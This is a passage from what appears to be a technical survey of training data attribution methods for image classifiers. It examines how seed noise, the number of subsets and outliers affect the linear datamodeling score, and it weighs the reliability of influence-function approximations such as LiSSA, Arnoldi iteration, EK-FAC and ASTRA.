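Park and colleagues raised a related concern, that their method might be tuned to half-size subsets because it computes its scores from models trained on them. They tested this on CIFAR-2, the cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, by evaluating the same scores on subsets with 75% of the data. The scores still predicted the outputs, though somewhat less well, and queries with a high LDS at one size mostly had a high LDS at the other. Part of the drop comes from noise, since they trained only one model per subset for this comparison. They also cite their removal experiments, such as the one on CLIP, as evidence that the scores remain useful close to the full dataset. Those experiments are more relevant to the kayak question than the 75% test is, but they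 don't include ImageNet classifiers.

### Ranks instead of amounts

Using ranks in place of the margins themselves loses very little. Vary and colleagues computed LDS with both the Spearman and the Pearson correlation in 220 settings, covering CIFAR-10 and two language tasks, and the results differed by at most about 0.02. The reason is that predictions and margins were close to jointly normal (both bell-shaped, with a straight-line relationship between them), and for such data the two correlations satisfy a fixed formula:

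Spearman = (6/π) × arcsin(Pearson/2)

A Pearson correlation of 0.5, for example, corresponds to a Spearman correlation of 0.48. Sums over many images tend to be bell-shaped, so this relationship probably holds on ImageNet too.

But both correlations ignore scale. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves LDS unchanged, so a method can have a high LDS even when its predicted changes in the margin are wrong by a factor of 1,000. Anyone who wants to know whether removing some images would change a prediction has to calibrate the scores first, for example by comparing predicted and measured changes for a few removals.

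LDS also can't confirm the sign of a score. In the four-image example, adding 5 to every score changes image 4 from harmful (−2) to helpful (3). Each subset contains two images, so all four predictions rise by 10, which leaves their order and the LDS of 0.8 unchanged. The same holds whenever the subsets are the same size. A high LDS supports the claim that one image helps the query more than another, but showing that an image lowers the margin requires a different test, such as removing it along with similar images.

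### Averaging over queries

An average LDS of 0.2 could come from a correlation of 0.2 on every query, or from 0.8 on a quarter of the queries and zero on the rest. In the second case, the method would be very useful if one could tell in advance which queries were in that quarter.

The LDS of a single query is noisy. With 100 subsets, predictions unrelated to the margins still give correlations that scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so a method may have no predictive power on a query with an LDS of 0.15. The average over 2,000 queries is much more precise, with a 95% interval of about ±0.006 for the best ImageNet result. To identify the queries on which a method works, one would need to select them with one set of subsets and confirm them with another.

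Some of the variation between queries comes from the queries themselves. On CIFAR-2, Park and colleagues found that their method tended to do better on the same queries as datamodels did. This is probably because the outputs for some queries barely change from one random half of the training set to another, which leaves little for any method to predict. Such queries lower the average but are weak evidence about the quality of the attribution scores.

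The average also depends on which queries are used. On ImageNet, 2,000 random validation images amount to two per class, and the classifier gets most of them right. People who use attribution to find bad data care more about the classifier's errors. A method could do poorly on misclassified images and still have a respectable average, so a separate LDS for those images would be worth reporting. It would need no further training.

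### Outliers and the top of the ranking

Because LDS ranks the sums and not the individual scores, a single wrong score can lower it considerably. If image 3 in the example had a score of 100 instead of 0, perhaps because of a numerical error, the predictions would be 4, 103, −1 and 98, and the correlation would fall from 0.8 to 0.4.

The same thing can happen at any scale. If one irrelevant training image has a score larger than all the others combined, every subset that contains it ranks above every subset that lacks it, and the remaining scores only determine the order within each half. On average, this halves the LDS. A second outlier, much smaller than the first but still larger than all the remaining scores combined, would halve it again. Someone looking at the method's top 100 images would still see 98 sensible ones and two odd ones.

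Small errors across many scores can also lower the LDS. If each of ImageNet's 1.28 million scores has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.001, the resulting errors in the predictions for half-size subsets have a standard deviation of about 0.57, while including or omitting an image with a true effect of 0.5 contributes a standard deviation of only 0.25. Park and colleagues reduce this noise on ImageNet by shrinking the scores until only 1,000 per query are nonzero. Without such a step, a method could correctly identify the most influential images and still have a low LDS, as Feldman and Zhang's estimator probably would.

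A method can also have a good LDS without ranking the right images at the top. Suppose a crude method gives every training image from the query's class a score of 1 and every other image a score of 0. Suppose also that the true effects within the class have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and that all other images have no effect. Without seed noise, the method would have an LDS of about 0.69, even though it doesn't rank the 1,300 images within the class. Real effects are surely less tidy, but the example shows why the top-ranked images need a separate check, which requires removing them and retraining.

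### Groups and single removals

LDS has these weaknesses, but its main advantage over comparing scores directly with leave-one-out effects is that group effects are far easier to measure. Suppose a query depends on 1,000 training images, each with the same small effect on the margin. Choosing a random half of the training set moves the margin with a standard deviation about 16 times the effect of removing one of those images. Measuring the single removal equally well therefore takes about 250 times as many runs. Bae and colleagues, who chose LDS over leave-one-out for their own evaluation, warn that the effect of removing one example from a particular training run "may be noisy and idiosyncratic".

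Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) tested nine attribution methods against both leave-one-out effects and LDS in *dattri*, a software library and benchmark. For logistic regression, where retraining gives nearly the same model every time, all nine did better than random scores on both. For neural networks, none did better than random on leave-one-out effects, while six did on LDS. This is a practical reason to use LDS, because a benchmark on which every method looks random can't help in choosing between them.

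It is less clear why the methods failed on leave-one-out effects. Seed noise may have hidden the true effects, so the scores could be more accurate than they appeared. Or the methods may predict the effects of large groups of images but get most individual images wrong, as the crude class-based method does. Using more seeds per removed image would distinguish these explanations, because averaging reduces noise but doesn't correct a bad score. On ImageNet, this is feasible only for a small number of images with large effects.

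## How training randomness distorts the score

LDS compares predicted margins with margins averaged over several seeds. This assumes that attribution should explain what a training procedure produces on average, but someone debugging a single classifier may want an explanation of that particular model.

### One model or the average over seeds

Suppose that 60% of the models trained on ImageNet with different seeds label a certain image of a kayak "canoe", and the other 40% label it "paddle". Without the mislabeled kayaks in the training set, only 20% would label it "canoe". If we attribute the average output over seeds, the mislabeled kayaks contribute to the label "canoe". This attribution is the same for every model the training procedure could produce, including those that output "paddle".

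The owner of one "canoe" model may instead want to know whether that model would have given a different label without these images. This question has a definite answer only if retraining uses the same initial weights and data order, and gives the removed images zero weight whenever they appear. MAGIC aims to estimate this single-model effect. In the example, at least two thirds of the "canoe" models would change their label, but the averages don't show which ones. Removing the images may therefore prevent the "canoe" label for most seeds but not for the owner's model.

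Other researchers have continued training the finished model without the image in question. Bae and colleagues warn that the resulting change may come mostly from the additional training steps rather than the missing image, especially if the model had not converged.

If two models trained on the same images with different seeds predict "canoe" and "paddle", the data alone can't explain the difference, whether attribution targets the average model or a single one. Scores for the average are identical for both models because they depend only on the training set and the procedure. Scores for single models can differ, for instance if one model saw the mislabeled kayaks late in training and the other saw them early, but then the order of the data, which the seed determines, accounts for the difference.

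Bae and colleagues define attribution in terms of the average over seeds, and LDS tests attributions against the same average. Most gradient methods, however, compute their scores from the parameters of one trained model. Such a method could describe that model perfectly and still have a low LDS if the model depends on the data in an unusual way.

### How seed noise lowers the score

Let F(S) be a query's average margin over all possible seeds after training on subset S. A single run gives F(S) + ε, where ε is the effect of the seed and averages to zero for every subset. Write σ_F² for the variance of F(S) from one subset to another, and σ_ε² for the variance of ε. If someone averages R runs per subset, the variance of the observed margins across subsets is

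σ_F² + σ_ε²/R

The covariance between the margins and a method's predictions stays the same, because the noise is unrelated to the predictions. A Pearson correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, and the noise increases one of these. With λ = σ_ε²/σ_F², the ratio of seed noise to signal, the result is

observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

The "true" correlation is the one an unlimited number of seeds would give. The psychologist Charles Spearman published this formula for measurement error in 1904, and Vary and colleagues apply it to LDS. The drop in correlation is systematic, so adding more subsets doesn't reduce it.

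The table shows the Pearson correlation that a perfect predictor would reach, given the λ that Vary and colleagues measured for the median query. In QNLI, a language model predicts whether a sentence answers a question, and in WikiText-2 it predicts Wikipedia text.

| Task and network | λ | 1 seed | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
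| QNLI, BERT | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The two language models start from pretrained weights, so their runs share most of their starting point, which probably explains some of the gap. The ImageNet models that Park and colleagues used for LDS start from random weights, as the CIFAR-10 models do, but Vary and colleagues do not report λ for ImageNet. It could well be higher than on CIFAR-10, because random halves of ImageNet are so similar.

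λ also differs between queries, and it is large for those whose average margin barely changes with the subset. For a query with a λ of 20, even a perfect predictor would reach only 0.45 with five seeds.

For any one query, seed noise shrinks every method's correlation by the same factor, so two methods tested on the same retrained models keep their order but score closer together. Their order is less reliable when correlations are averaged over queries. If one method does well mainly on noisy queries and the other mainly on less noisy ones, using more seeds could reverse their order.

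The LDS can differ a lot between papers because they use different numbers of seeds. With a λ of 3.43, the same attribution scores would get an LDS about 20% higher with the 20 seeds Bae and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 than with Park and colleagues' five. Bae and colleagues saw the LDS of several methods rise with the number of seeds, so they used as many as they could.

### Correcting for seed noise

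Training more seeds per subset reduces the distortion from training randomness but takes a lot of compute. If the total number of runs is fixed, it also leaves fewer subsets from which to compute the correlation. Vary and colleagues derive a bound on the error of plain averaging when the runs are split optimally between seeds and subsets. Halving that bound takes eight times as many runs.

Their alternative is to estimate the seed noise and subtract it.

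1. Train at least two models with different seeds on each subset.
2. For each subset, compute the average of the margins and the variance between them.
3. Average these variances over all subsets, which gives an estimate of σ_ε².
4. Compute the variance of the average margins across subsets and subtract σ_ε²/R, which gives an estimate of σ_F².
5. Divide the covariance between the predictions and the average margins by the standard deviation of the predictions and by σ_F.

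Suppose a query's runs, with two seeds per subset, have a seed variance of 3.43 and a variance of 2.715 between subset averages. Averaging two seeds halves the seed variance to 1.715, and subtracting this from 2.715 leaves σ_F² = 1, the variance due to the subsets themselves. If the observed correlation is 0.30, the corrected one is 0.30 × √2.715, or about 0.49. With this correction, halving the error bound takes only four times as many runs.

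Two seeds per subset are enough because the estimate pools all the subsets. A variance computed from two runs is nearly useless by itself, but the average of 100 such variances has an error of about 14% if the noise is normally distributed. That error can still matter for a noisy query, because step 4 subtracts one large number from another. In their experiments, Vary and colleagues kept the estimate of σ_F² at or above a quarter of the observed variance, so with two seeds, queries whose λ is above 6 keep some of the distortion. Averaging over queries removes only part of the remaining error, because every query uses the same training runs.

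Vary and colleagues tested the correction on CIFAR-10 and the two language tasks. They computed reference scores from half of the seeds and estimates from the other half. As the number of runs grew, the plain averages stopped improving at about the levels the formula predicts, while the corrected estimates kept getting closer to the reference scores. On CIFAR-10, the correction with two seeds had much less bias than plain averaging with 20.

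The same method can also produce a score comparable with published ones, which include the distortion from five seeds. With two seeds per subset, a researcher subtracts only the difference between the noise in a two-seed average and the noise in a five-seed average, (1/2 − 1/5)σ_ε². On the three tasks, this matched the accuracy of training five seeds per subset with roughly two to five times fewer runs. If Park and colleagues' ImageNet protocol used two seeds for each of its 100 subsets, it would take 200 runs instead of 500, or about two and a half days on one A100 instead of six.

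### Noise in the attribution scores

The predictions are noisy as well, because scores computed from a model trained with another seed would be different. Averaging the scores from E models reduces this noise in the same way that averaging over seeds reduces noise in the margins. If c is the ratio of attribution noise to the stable part of the predictions, then approximately

correlation with E models = correlation with unlimited models / √(1 + c/E)

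Correcting the LDS for noise in the margins makes it a fairer measure of the attribution scores, because that noise comes from the test. Noise in the scores, however, is a real fault in them. Anyone who computes attributions from one model gets that noise, so an LDS corrected for it would overstate the quality of their attributions.

Vary and colleagues therefore use this formula only to forecast how well a larger ensemble would do. They estimate c by subtracting one model's predictions from another's for the same subsets, which cancels the stable part and leaves only noise. If c is 4 and two models give a correlation of 0.20, ten models should give 0.20 × √(3/1.4), or 0.29.

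Forecasts from two models came within 0.008 of the measured LDS of larger ensembles on CIFAR-10 and QNLI, and within 0.005 on WikiText-2. The one exception was TRAK on CIFAR-10 with one model per set of scores, where the scores vary so much that the forecast needed five sets. Training more models on ImageNet takes a lot of compute, so a forecast from the first few would help in deciding whether to train ten, but nobody has reported one for ImageNet.

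### Too few subsets

A small number of subsets makes LDS noisy, and it also introduces a bias. The size of the bias depends on a second rank correlation, Kendall's τ. To compute τ, take every pair of subsets, and subtract the share of pairs that the predictions and the margins put in opposite orders from the share that they put in the same order. If ρ is the Spearman correlation over all possible subsets, the average value computed from M of them is

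((M − 2)ρ + 3τ)/(M + 1)

The sample Spearman correlation is, on average, a mixture of the population values of Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ. A subset's rank counts how many other subsets lie below it. The Spearman formula multiplies each subset's rank among the predictions by its rank among the margins, which pairs every comparison of that subset in one list with every comparison of it in the other. When both comparisons in a pair involve the same other subset, the pair shows only whether the two lists order those two subsets alike, which is what τ measures. With few subsets, such pairs make up a large part of the total.

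The bias is 3(τ − ρ)/(M + 1). For bell-shaped data, τ is closer to zero than ρ, so the bias pulls LDS toward zero. The table assumes such data with a Pearson correlation of 0.5, which gives ρ = 0.483 and τ = 0.333.

| Subsets | Weight on τ | Average sample LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 0.393 |
| 10 | 27% | 0.442 |
| 32 | 9% | 0.469 |
| 100 | 3% | 0.478 |

With the usual 100 subsets, the bias is smaller than most differences between methods. With four subsets, it lowers the score by almost a fifth. Averaging over more queries doesn't reduce the bias, because it has the same direction for every query.

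Vary and colleagues remove this bias with an estimator that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948. It replaces the sample correlation r with ((M + 1)r − 3t)/(M − 2), where t is the sample value of τ. The corrected value is right on average but erratic for a single query, so the estimator is useful mainly because evaluations average over many queries. In the four-image example from the definition of LDS, r is 0.8 and t is 0.67, so the corrected value is 1, even though the method put two of the subsets in the wrong order.

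In a test on CIFAR-10 with 2,000 queries, Vary and colleagues estimated the LDS from small samples of their 300 subsets and compared the estimates with the LDS computed on all 300. With the correction, four subsets gave a typical error of 3.2%. The corrected estimate from 32 subsets was as accurate as the uncorrected estimate from 96. Each margin was averaged over 40 seeds, so even the four-subset estimate used 160 trained models. The gains were similar in a test with five seeds, which also covered two other attribution methods and MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

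The saving would matter most for larger ImageNet networks. At the speed of Feldman and Zhang's ResNet-50 runs, training on 32 subsets with two seeds each would take about 26,000 processor-hours, compared with 200,000 for the usual protocol. Vary and colleagues tested the corrections only on much smaller problems, so these 64 runs may be too few for a useful estimate on ImageNet.

### What the corrections assume

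The seeds for retraining must be independent of each other and of the seeds behind the attribution scores, so the same trained models can't be used for both purposes. A seed used for many subsets may raise the margin by the same amount on all of them. That shift doesn't affect the correlation, so counting it as noise would make the correction too large. The WikiText-2 runs reused seeds across subsets, so Vary and colleagues first subtracted each seed's average margin.

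The noise corrections apply to the Pearson correlation. Converting the result to the usual Spearman LDS relies on the near-normality described earlier, and across the same 220 settings the conversion was off by less than 0.006 on average over queries. Averaging over seeds brought the CIFAR-10 margins closer to normal, but some departures from normality remained on QNLI, and they grew on WikiText-2. On ImageNet, averaging could move the margins closer to normal or further from it. The correction for few subsets doesn't assume near-normality.

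### Effects on the spread of outputs

These corrections all improve an estimate of how the average margin depends on the training data. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that the average is too narrow a target. They treat each training run as a random draw from a distribution of possible models, and they want attribution to predict how that distribution would change if the training set changed. An example's influence is then some measure of the difference between the distributions of outputs with and without it in the training set. Possible measures include the difference in means (the one LDS tests), the change in variance, and the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the outputs have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

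These measures can pick out different examples. In a small regression problem with one input, removing one training point shifted the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from seed to seed. A ranking by average effect put a different point first. For the imaginary kayak, some training images might have little effect on the average margin but make the label depend less on the seed. Those images would matter to anyone who wants retraining to give repeatable results.

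Mlodozeniec and colleagues also ranked 20 random removals of 10% of the training data by their effects on small networks, estimating each effect from 50 seeds. On MNIST, the top tenth by change in mean shared 54% of its members with the top tenth by Wasserstein distance, but only 11% with the top tenth by change in variance, compared with 10% expected by chance. The 11% overlap may partly reflect noise, since a variance estimated from 50 runs has an error of about 20% and the top tenth contains only two removals.

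They propose replacing the mean in LDS with one of the other measures, and recommend the Wasserstein distance for benchmarks. Unlike the ordinary score, this version would penalize a method whose predicted changes have the right order but the wrong size. Repeating their design on ImageNet would require training 1,000 models on 90% of the data and 50 on all of it. At the speed of Park and colleagues' small ImageNet network, that would take about 23 days on one A100.

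### Single removals with hundreds of seeds

Bae and colleagues found that LDS fell sharply for every method when each training subset lacked only one example. The formula for seed noise may explain this, because the signal is then only the variation between models that each lack a different image. If the standard deviation of that signal is a tenth of the standard deviation across seeds, λ is 100, and a perfect predictor would reach a correlation of 0.10 with one seed, 0.22 with five and 0.71 with 100.

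Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that leave-one-out is noisy but still valid, because averaging over enough seeds reveals the effect of removing a single example. They tested this on a dataset of about 1,000 concrete samples, using a small network that predicts strength from eight inputs. They predicted the effect of each removal by tracing how a small change in that example's weight carries through the steps of training. Results from individual retrained models had almost no correlation with these predictions, but the correlation rose as they averaged over more seeds, approaching 0.9 with several hundred. The retrained models used different seeds from the original ones, so the result doesn't depend on repeating a particular training run.

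At least in this case, noise hid effects that the method had predicted well, and it may have done the same in the leave-one-out failures in *dattri*. But the test covers only one method on one small regression network, and cruder methods may still mispredict the effects of single images.

The approach doesn't scale to typical ImageNet images. If the effect of a typical example shrinks in proportion to dataset size, it is over 1,000 times smaller on ImageNet. The number of seeds needed grows with the square of that factor, so several hundred seeds would become several hundred million.

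### What a low score on ImageNet can mean

The best LDS on ImageNet in Park and colleagues' evaluation, 0.19 with five seeds and 100 subsets, underestimates the noise-free score. Using only 100 subsets lowers it by about 0.002. The effect of seed noise depends on λ, which is unknown for ImageNet. If λ were 3.43 for every query, its value for the median CIFAR-10 query, the noise-free LDS would be about 0.25. If λ were 20, it would be 0.43. Seed noise could explain the entire shortfall from 1 only if λ were about 120, or 35 times the CIFAR-10 value. Errors in the attribution scores and non-additive effects of training examples therefore probably account for much of the shortfall.

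The score is still good evidence that the method predicts something. Noise that is independent of the predictions can lower a correlation but can't create one, and the score's interval of ±0.006 is far from zero. A much lower score, such as 0.02, would be hard to explain by differences between seeds, because even with a λ of 20 the noise-free value would be below 0.05.

A lower LDS on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 doesn't prove that a method gets worse as the dataset grows, because λ may have grown too. Anyone who saved the separate margins of the five models trained on each ImageNet subset could estimate λ for each query without training another model.

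## Influence functions and methods that follow training step by step

Retraining shows what happens when the training set changes. Influence functions estimate this from one trained model, using calculus instead of more training. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s to measure how strongly a fitted model depends on a single data point, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017. Later methods apply the same calculus to the whole course of training.

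### Deriving the formula

Let J(θ) be the average loss over the n training images when the network has parameters θ, and let Lᵢ(θ) be the loss on training image i. Now give image i a small extra weight ε, so that training minimizes

J(θ) + ε Lᵢ(θ)

Setting ε to −1/n cancels the image's share of the average, which amounts to removing it. At the minimum the gradient is zero:

∇J(θ) + ε∇Lᵢ(θ) = 0

If ε changes slightly, θ has to move so that this equation still holds. Differentiating it with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

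H × (dθ/dε) + ∇Lᵢ = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇Lᵢ

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how the loss curves in every direction. Multiplying dθ/dε by −1/n gives the shift in the parameters when image i is missing. A dot product with the gradient of the query's margin m turns that shift into a change in the margin. With the leave-one-out effect defined as before (margin with the image minus margin without it), the result is

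estimated effect of image i = −(1/n) ∇m · H⁻¹∇Lᵢ

The training gradient ∇Lᵢ measures how strongly training on image i changes the parameters. In a fully trained model the gradients of all the images cancel, so removing one image leaves gradients that no longer cancel. A photo of a kayak with the training label "canoe" has a tiny gradient if the model already predicts that label with near certainty, and it usually gets a small score. An image that the model still gets wrong has a much larger gradient.

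The inverse Hessian H⁻¹ determines how far the parameters move in response to a training image's gradient. In a direction where the loss curves steeply, they move only a little because the loss on the other images rises quickly. Where the curvature is 1,000 times weaker, a gradient of the same size moves them 1,000 times as far. The query gradient ∇m then determines how much that movement changes the prediction being explained.

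### A case small enough to check by hand

Suppose we estimate a mean from the numbers 1, 2 and 6 by minimizing the average of ½(θ − x)². The minimum is at θ = 3. Without the 6 it is at θ = 1.5, so removing the 6 changes θ by −1.5. At θ = 3, the gradient of the loss on the 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, the Hessian is 1 and n is 3, so the formula gives a predicted change of (1/3) × (−3) = −1.

The predicted change is too small because the formula uses the curvature of the full dataset. The 6 supplies a third of that curvature, and without it the estimate is easier to move. For a mean of n numbers, the formula gives (n − 1)/n of the true change, which is 67% for three numbers and over 99.9999% for a dataset the size of ImageNet.

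The formula again underestimates the change when we remove many examples at once. If we remove half of the numbers, it predicts only half of the true change. LDS can't detect this error, because the predictions are too small by the same factor for every half-size subset.

### What goes wrong in deep networks

The derivation of influence functions assumes that training ends at the only minimum of a bowl-shaped loss. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets this assumption, and influence estimates for it closely match the results of retraining. Deep networks violate the assumption in several ways, all of which persist as the dataset grows.

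A network with more parameters than training images usually has many minima that fit the data equally well. ResNet-18 has about nine parameters for every ImageNet training image. The minimum that training reaches depends on the initial weights, but the influence function formula describes only a small move away from the current minimum.

Training also tends to stop before the gradient reaches zero, so the parameters would keep moving if training continued, even with no image removed. The formula leaves this movement out.

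Some directions have almost no curvature, so the inverse Hessian greatly amplifies small errors in them. If the curvature in any direction is exactly zero, the inverse doesn't exist. Curvature can also be negative, which means training has stopped at a saddle point instead of a minimum.

To fix this, researchers usually replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix G, which is computed by treating the network's outputs as a linear function of its parameters and so never has negative curvature. They also add a constant δ, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses this combination, G + δI, as does most recent work.

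Damping can change the scores a lot. Suppose a network has two parameters, with curvatures of 10 and 0.01. Let the training gradient be (1, 0.1) and the query gradient (1, 1). Without damping, the product ∇m · H⁻¹∇Lᵢ is 1/10 + 0.1/0.01 = 10.1, nearly all of it from the flat direction. With damping of 0.1, the product falls to about 1.0. Damping has the same effect as a penalty on moving away from the trained parameters, so the score no longer estimates the effect of unrestricted retraining.

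### Making the inverse Hessian affordable

For ResNet-18, H is an 11.7 million by 11.7 million matrix. Storing it would take about 550 terabytes, and inverting it is infeasible. But software can multiply H or G by a vector without forming the matrix, in a small multiple of the time it takes to compute a gradient. Most methods use such products to find u = (G + δI)⁻¹∇m once for each query. They then take the dot product of u with every training gradient, which requires a pass over the whole training set.

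Koh and Liang used an iterative solver called LiSSA. It starts with a guess for u and repeats the update

u ← u + α(∇m − (G + δI)u)

where α is a step size and each step estimates G from a small batch of images. The steepest direction limits α, so progress in flat directions is slow. Suppose that the curvatures, including damping, range from 0.01 to 50 and that α is 0.01. The error in the steepest direction halves at every step, but in the flattest it takes about 23,000 steps to remove 90% of it. After 1,000 steps, the solver has found only about a tenth of the answer there. Wang and colleagues show that stopping after K steps acts roughly like extra damping of 1/(αK), which in this example is 0.1.

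*Scaling Up Influence Functions* (Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues, 2021) avoids running a solver for every query by using Arnoldi iteration, a standard way to find the directions in which a large matrix acts most strongly.

1. Multiply a random vector by H about 200 times, and build 200 perpendicular directions from the results.
2. Within these directions, find those with the largest curvature and keep a few dozen.
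3. For every image, record how far its gradient points along each direction kept.
4. To score a pair of images, multiply their entries for each direction, divide by the curvature, and add up the results.

Schioppa and colleagues kept around 50 directions, according to *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023), which uses influence scores to group a model's mistakes. With 50 directions, the entries for all of ImageNet would take up only 256 MB.

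Schioppa and colleagues keep the directions with the largest curvature, although these count least in the inverse, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out. They argue that gradients lie mostly along these directions, and that errors in estimating the curvature do far more damage along flat ones. Keeping the directions that count most in the inverse worked less well when they tried it.

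Wang and colleagues nevertheless found that flat directions matter. When they restricted influence scores to high-curvature directions, LDS dropped substantially on MNIST and FashionMNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures. The two findings are compatible if flat directions contain useful information that only an accurate solver can recover. Schioppa and colleagues also measured success differently, mainly by testing whether self-influence picks out corrupted training examples.

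EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) keeps all directions but simplifies the matrix. It treats layers as independent of one another, and each layer's inputs as independent of the gradients at its outputs. Each layer's curvature matrix then splits into two smaller matrices. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature matrix has a trillion entries, but the two factors have only a million each. EK-FAC then corrects the curvature estimate along each of the resulting directions. These simplifications introduce a bias that more computation doesn't remove. Convolutional layers, which most image classifiers use, require further assumptions, such as that gradients at different positions in the image are uncorrelated.

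Wang and colleagues' method, ASTRA, combines EK-FAC with the iterative solver by dividing each update by EK-FAC's estimate of the curvature. For example, if the true curvature is 0.01 in a flat direction and 50 in a steep one, and EK-FAC estimates them as 0.02 and 40, the division changes the solver's effective curvatures to 0.5 and 1.25. A step of size 1 then halves the error in the flat direction and cuts it to a quarter in the steep one. Starting from zero, the first step gives the plain EK-FAC answer, and later steps correct it. In their tests, ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps.

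For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, influence functions with EK-FAC had an LDS of 0.25, while ASTRA with scores averaged over several trained models reached 0.6. Averaging accounts for part of that difference, but single-model ASTRA also beat EK-FAC in almost every setting. Wang and colleagues didn't test ASTRA on ImageNet. Its extra steps should not be the main obstacle there, because 200 steps with batches of 1,000 images use less than a sixth of the training set, and scoring needs a full pass over the set anyway.

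### Influence functions on large vision models

Schioppa and colleagues ran Arnoldi iteration on ResNet-50 and on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The largest, ViT-L32, has 300 million parameters and was trained on ImageNet and the larger ImageNet-21k. Finding its top 200 directions took 15 hours on one four-core TPUv2 processor, and the result can be reused for every query.

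To check the scores, they fine-tuned ViT-L32 on CIFAR-10, gave wrong labels to 10% of the test images, and tested whether high self-influence picked those images out. Training had ended at a saddle point, so they used only directions with positive curvature. Arnoldi did slightly better than a random projection that ignores curvature, and they suggest that curvature may be unnecessary for this task. In a similar test on machine translation, Arnoldi was clearly better. Neither test shows whether the scores predict how removing images would change the prediction for another image.

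For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, they displayed the training images with the highest self-influence and those most influential for a query. This shows that the computation is feasible, but displaying images is as weak a check here as for any other method. They also studied the effect of leaving images with high or low self-influence out of ImageNet, which again concerns the value of images to the model as a whole, not to a chosen query.

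### The dispute over reliability

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence functions with retraining on networks of increasing size. They began with Iris, a tiny dataset of flower measurements, where they could compute the exact Hessian. The Spearman correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but only 0.51 without it. Because the Hessian was exact, an inexact solver can't explain the drop.

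On larger datasets, the 40 training images with the highest scores for a query were removed one at a time, and training was continued briefly from the finished model. With weight decay, and with the highest-loss test image as the query, the correlation between the scores and the measured effects of removal on MNIST was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters but 0.22 for ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, the correlation for ResNet-50 was 0.36 for the highest-loss query and 0.09 for a query with median loss.

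Basu and colleagues ran their ImageNet experiment on a ResNet-50 with two randomly chosen queries, a kit fox and a gila monster. They computed scores for the whole training set and selected the top 50 images for each query. They then removed these images one at a time, each time training for two more epochs (passes over the data) from the finished weights. The correlations between the scores and the actual changes in loss were all below 0.15. The top images for the kit fox included dingoes and a red wolf, but also an iguana and an African elephant.

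This experiment is weak evidence against influence functions. With only 50 removals, a correlation of 0.15 is compatible with a true value from slightly negative to about 0.4. The measured effects were also unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model for two more epochs without removing any images, the loss on one query fell by 0.68. That query must have been the kit fox, because the loss on the gila monster was only 0.08 before the extra training. A shift shared by all 50 retrained models would not affect the correlation, but Basu and colleagues report that results varied widely among these models. They suggest removing groups of images instead, as LDS does.

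*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) divides the difference between influence-function estimates and the results of retraining into five parts.

| Source of mismatch | What differs |
|---|---|
| Warm start | Retraining starts from the initial weights, while the formula starts from the trained ones |
| Proximity | Damping keeps the parameters close to their trained values |
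| Non-convergence | Continued training changes the model even if no image is missing |
| Linearization | The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line |
| Solver | The method only approximates the inverse Hessian |

Bae, Ng and colleagues measured each part of the gap between influence function estimates and retraining by how much it changed the network's outputs on the training set. Warm start, proximity and non-convergence were the largest parts in every task. The researchers interpret these parts as evidence that influence functions estimate something other than the effect of retraining, rather than as errors.

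They call the answer to that question the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It is the set of parameters that minimizes

(average divergence from the old predictions) − (1/n) × (loss on image i) + (δ/2) × (squared distance from the trained parameters)

The divergence is zero when the model's outputs on the training images don't change. For the usual classification loss, minimizing it amounts to training on the model's own earlier probabilities instead of the labels. For a mislabeled kayak image, the PBRF describes how a trained classifier would change if its loss on that image rose slightly while its other predictions and its weights changed as little as possible.

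The table shows Spearman correlations between influence functions and three ways of computing the effect of removing an image from MNIST.

| Network | Retraining from the initial weights | Retraining from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

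Each correlation is computed from about 20 removals, so chance alone produces values of around ±0.23. The correlations with the PBRF are well outside that range for every network, while those with retraining from the initial weights are all indistinguishable from zero.

The agreement with the PBRF shows that the approximations work on these networks. But the PBRF uses the same damping and starting point as the formula, so the agreement doesn't show what retraining would do. Bae, Ng and colleagues argue that many uses, such as finding mislabeled images, don't require an exact match with retraining. Basu and colleagues' criticism still applies to predicting the effect of removing a single image.

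Later work is more encouraging. Wang and colleagues report LDS values of 0.5 or more, which would be impossible if the attribution scores described only the PBRF and had nothing to do with retraining. Their results probably differ from the tests on single images partly because LDS is less noisy.

Wang and colleagues' results also complicate the claim that solver error is minor, since their better solver improved LDS considerably. Bae, Ng and colleagues used LiSSA and measured distances between outputs. Wang and colleagues improved on EK-FAC and measured rankings, and a small error in the outputs can still put many subsets in the wrong order.

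In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) returned to the earlier experiments. They first verified influence functions where the loss is convex, then examined the metrics and procedures researchers use for validation. Examining validation was sensible, given how noisy the retrained models in the ImageNet experiment were.

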